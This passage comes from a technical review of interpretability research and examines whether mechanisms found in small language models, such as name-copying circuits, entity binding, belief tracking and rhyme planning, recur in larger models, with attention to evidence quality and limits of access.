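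Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm stayed the same only on the name task. In the 160-million-parameter model, one group of heads detects that a name has already occurred. A second group uses this to steer later heads away from the repeated name. A third group copies the other name to the output, while some further heads lower the probability of the repeated one. To see whether other models worked this way, they used path patching, which measures how much one group of heads affects the answer through another group:

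1. Run the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", and on a version in which Mary gives the drink.
2. Run the first prompt again, but give one head its output from the second prompt and hold the other heads at their original outputs. Record what this does to a later group of heads, $R$.
3. Run the first prompt once more with only $R$ set to the recorded values, and measure how far the preference for "Mary" falls.

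For each step of the algorithm, they then calculated

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{total effect through } R \text{ of the heads with the expected role}}{\text{total effect through } R \text{ of all heads that feed into } R}.$$

For the last step, the share is calculated by comparing direct effects on the output instead. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They stayed fairly level for the rest of training once the circuit had formed.

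That is good evidence that the same kinds of head account for much of the behavior at each size. It is weaker evidence than a high IIA would be that the models share one algorithm. Path patching copies activations between prompts, but Tigges and colleagues measured the average change in the model's preference and did not check whether each swap produced the answer a high-level model predicts. They came closest to such a check with the second group of heads. When they removed the positional information these heads carry but kept the information about the name itself, later heads attended less to the right name and more to the repeated one. Their standard for the first step was loose. A head counted as having the expected role if it scored above average on either of two attention tests, although they also inspected these heads by hand.

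Individual heads changed considerably during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model's performance held steady because other heads took over. The components in a circuit generally changed less in larger models, though the circuit for "he" and "she" shifted substantially even late in training. Larger models also used bigger circuits, with more heads sharing the same role. The correlation between model size and the number of components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks.

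Some differences affected the roles themselves. The larger models used a type of head that attends to earlier copies of the current word, which the 160-million-parameter model lacked. More surprisingly, the effect of the heads that suppress repeated words differed between model families. They hurt performance in the original GPT-2 circuit by lowering the probability of the right name, but help in Pythia by lowering the probability of the wrong one. Someone who had studied only GPT-2 would have wrongly predicted that removing these heads from Pythia would improve its performance.

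Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested larger models on a more abstract piece of grammar. "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object, such as "her". They used activation patching to trace how information about "who" reaches the verb. In Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, a small number of components carried this information in several different sentence constructions. In models with more layers, these components were in earlier layers. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models have the same number of layers but different widths, and they gave similar results, so depth seems to affect the location more than width does. Two Gemma models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters, showed similar trends. As with the Pythia circuits, the experiments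 measured how strongly components affect the answer, not IIA.

### One high-level model at several sizes

Work on entity binding, the task of connecting each person in a list with the right item, comes closer to testing causal abstraction across model sizes. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) reported that models attach matching internal labels to things that belong together. They observed this in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families, so the claim covers only models above some size threshold.

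Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found the mixture of three binding mechanisms, ran the same interventions on three sizes of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), four of Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion) and two of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). The share of answers that match a mechanism's prediction is in effect the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for that mechanism. All nine models relied on the positional mechanism mainly at the beginning and end of the list.

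Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to find the right layer separately in each model, and the strengths of the mechanisms varied. In Qwen, the positional mechanism became more effective as the models grew, so strengths measured in the 3-billion-parameter model would have poorly predicted those in the 72-billion-parameter model. They fitted their combined formula only to a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Results from the larger models therefore support the general pattern, but do not show that the formula accurately predicts each answer's probability in those models.

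The largest test, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), uses stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model must answer a question about what one character believes a container holds. The proposed algorithm labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. It uses the labels of the character and container in the question to find the position of the right drink, then uses that position to fetch the drink.

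One intervention tests whether the activations at the last word hold the drink itself or only its position in the story. Suppose the base story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. In the source story, the right answer is tea, which comes first. The experimenters copy those activations from the source into the base. The answer should change to tea if they hold the drink, but if they hold only its position, it should change to beer, which is the right answer to neither story.

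In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, copying at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced beer, while copying after layer 56 produced tea in all 80 test cases. The model therefore seems to retrieve the drink between layers 52 and 56. Prakash and colleagues repeated these experiments on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at each layer, and concluded that both use the same algorithm.

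The three models come from two families and different releases, so they differ in more than size. In the 70-billion-parameter model, Prakash and colleagues also found small subspaces that carried the variables. They lacked the computing power to do this in the other two, where they swapped whole activation vectors. A whole vector can contain other information along with the variable, though the change to beer would be hard to explain without some representation of position. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly. Even 80 successes out of 80 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.7% at 95% confidence, and would provide little evidence about stories the model gets wrong.

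The subspaces also may not carry over to new text within one model. On a different set of stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B appeared to follow the same steps but represented the position of the answer in a significantly different subspace. Monitoring such a variable in a larger model will therefore probably require a new search, and perhaps a separate one for each kind of text.

The search for a subspace has more freedom in a wider layer, so IIA could rise with model size even if the networks represent the variable equally well. Each model therefore needs its own untrained baseline and its own test on new inputs. Using such a test, Kumon and Yanaka found that DAS scores fluctuated on unfamiliar vocabulary, whereas activation patching, which involves no fitting, gave consistent results.

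### Where models keep a rhyme

A mechanism can also appear in one large model and be absent from all the smaller models in the same family. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked language models to complete rhyming couplets. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", for example, a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Ma and Rui wanted to know whether models prepare the rhyme at the line break, before writing the second line, or look back to "fright" when they need the rhyme.

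They ran a model on a first line with a different rhyme, copied the activations at one position into the run on the original line, and counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, copying at the last word of the first line worked well in early layers but much less well from about layer 30. Copying at the line break became effective at about the same depth, and switched the rhyme 63% of the time at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 were mostly responsible for moving the information from the last word to the line break.

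Copying at the line break had almost no effect in the smaller Gemma models, in any Qwen3 model up to 32 billion parameters or in any Llama-3 model up to 70 billion. All of these kept relying on the last word. A researcher who had studied only the smaller Gemma models would have looked in the wrong place in the later layers of the largest Gemma model. Size alone does not produce the change, since Llama's 70-billion-parameter model lacks it and is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

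Probes would have been misleading predictors of which models used information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B used it, although a linear probe could read it in the largest model of each family. The probe signal also grew with model size. In Gemma, the probe's advantage at the line break over the first word of the new line rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

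The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. The contrast with the near-zero rates elsewhere is much clearer.

At a coarse level, all these models share a mechanism in which they read a rhyme sound and later pick a word to match it. That description correctly predicts that changing the first line's last word changes the rhyme, but an experimenter could not use it to decide where to intervene at layer 33.

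### An ability that smaller models lacked

Sometimes the small model has no mechanism to study. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model, answers multiple-choice exam questions. They measured how often three sizes of the model chose the right letter and, separately, how often each gave the text of the right option the highest probability. Guessing would score 25%.

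| Parameters | Right letter | Right text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had a little knowledge of the subjects but could not link an answer to its letter, even when the question only asked which option matched a given word. Only the largest model could do this, so Lieberum and colleagues had to study the ability in that model.

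Forty-five components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the direct positive effects on the right letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend to the right option's letter and copy it to the output. Earlier heads gather information about the content of the right option and pass it to these heads.

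An attention head weights each earlier word by comparing that word's key vector with the current word's query vector. For the correct letter heads, Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without reducing the heads' performance on ordinary exam questions. The keys for A, B, C and D lay near the corners of a tetrahedron, a three-dimensional shape.

This suggested that the subspace represents an option's place in the list, such as "second item". To test this, the researchers changed the prompts. The compressed heads still worked when the options had different punctuation between them or the introduction was missing. When random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which is based on the probability of the right letter. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these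 heads seemed not to contribute.

For random letters, the vectors pointed in roughly the same directions as before but lay closer to the average. The heads therefore seem to combine a fairly general representation of list position with something specific to the familiar letters. Other heads mostly attended to one particular letter regardless of which answer was right, so the model's general ability came from both general and specialised parts. An account based only on list position, such as "second item", would have predicted more success on unfamiliar labels than the model had.

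Models with about 7 billion parameters can learn to answer multiple-choice questions. Llama-3-8B, which is newer than the Chinchilla model that failed and nearly the same size, answers 65% of them correctly, and Huang and colleagues found a variable in it for the position of the chosen option. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller Chinchilla models failed because such questions were rare in their training data. If the small models in a large model's family can't do a task, a small model from a newer family that can do it may therefore be a better guide to the large model.

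### Reasons for and against projecting upward

The best reason to expect a mechanism to recur is that models of every size learn to predict text. Copying an earlier phrase or making a verb agree with its subject helps prediction whether a model has 100 million parameters or 100 billion. Trott argues that mechanisms closely tied to this objective are the most promising candidates for generalization, and found that heads attending to the previous token appeared earlier and more strongly in larger models. Models of different sizes that share training data should also learn common skills in a similar order if, as Tigges and colleagues suggest, models learn the most frequently useful skills first.

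A large network can, in principle, reproduce a small one's computation by leaving its extra units unused, and a general bias towards simple solutions would favour this. But training may produce a different solution. In modular addition experiments by Zhong and colleagues, networks with the same attention setting could learn the clock algorithm when narrow and the pizza algorithm when wide.

A larger model might also keep the small model's algorithm but use its extra capacity to store many answers directly, or to add backup components that act only when the main ones fail. Interchange interventions on the tested inputs could miss these additions. The growing number of heads in the Pythia circuits is compatible with such additions, but it could equally reflect one algorithm spread over more components.

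Another argument for recurrence, which Trott also discusses, is that larger models trained on more data may come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If so, two large models could resemble each other more than either resembles a small one. This would support generalizing from one large model to another, but it would be a poor reason to generalize from small models to large ones.

The choice of tasks probably makes recurrence look more common than it is. Comparing mechanisms across sizes requires tasks that the small models can do, and these tasks tend to be simple and have few good solutions. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more varied algorithms, would show different trends.

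### The distance to current frontier models

The largest model in any of these studies is Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024. Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot be sure whether a particular one is larger, or by how much. Parameter counts would not fully measure how much those models differ from the ones studied, because models of similar size can also differ, as the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla and Llama-3-8B do.

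Lack of access is a more definite obstacle. Outsiders cannot run interchange interventions on a model when the developer gives them only the model's answers. Lieberum and colleagues could study Chinchilla because they worked at Google DeepMind. Outside researchers have to wait for open models or rely on what developers publish about their own.

The tasks tested are also much simpler than many that current models perform. For Llama-3.1-405B, the evidence comes from short stories with two characters and two containers. When Prakash and colleagues added a third of each, none of the three models they tried could consistently solve the stories in which characters may watch one another, so they could not test the algorithm on that version. Current models write software and carry out long research tasks, for which nobody has a comparable high-level model to test. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability,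 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow.
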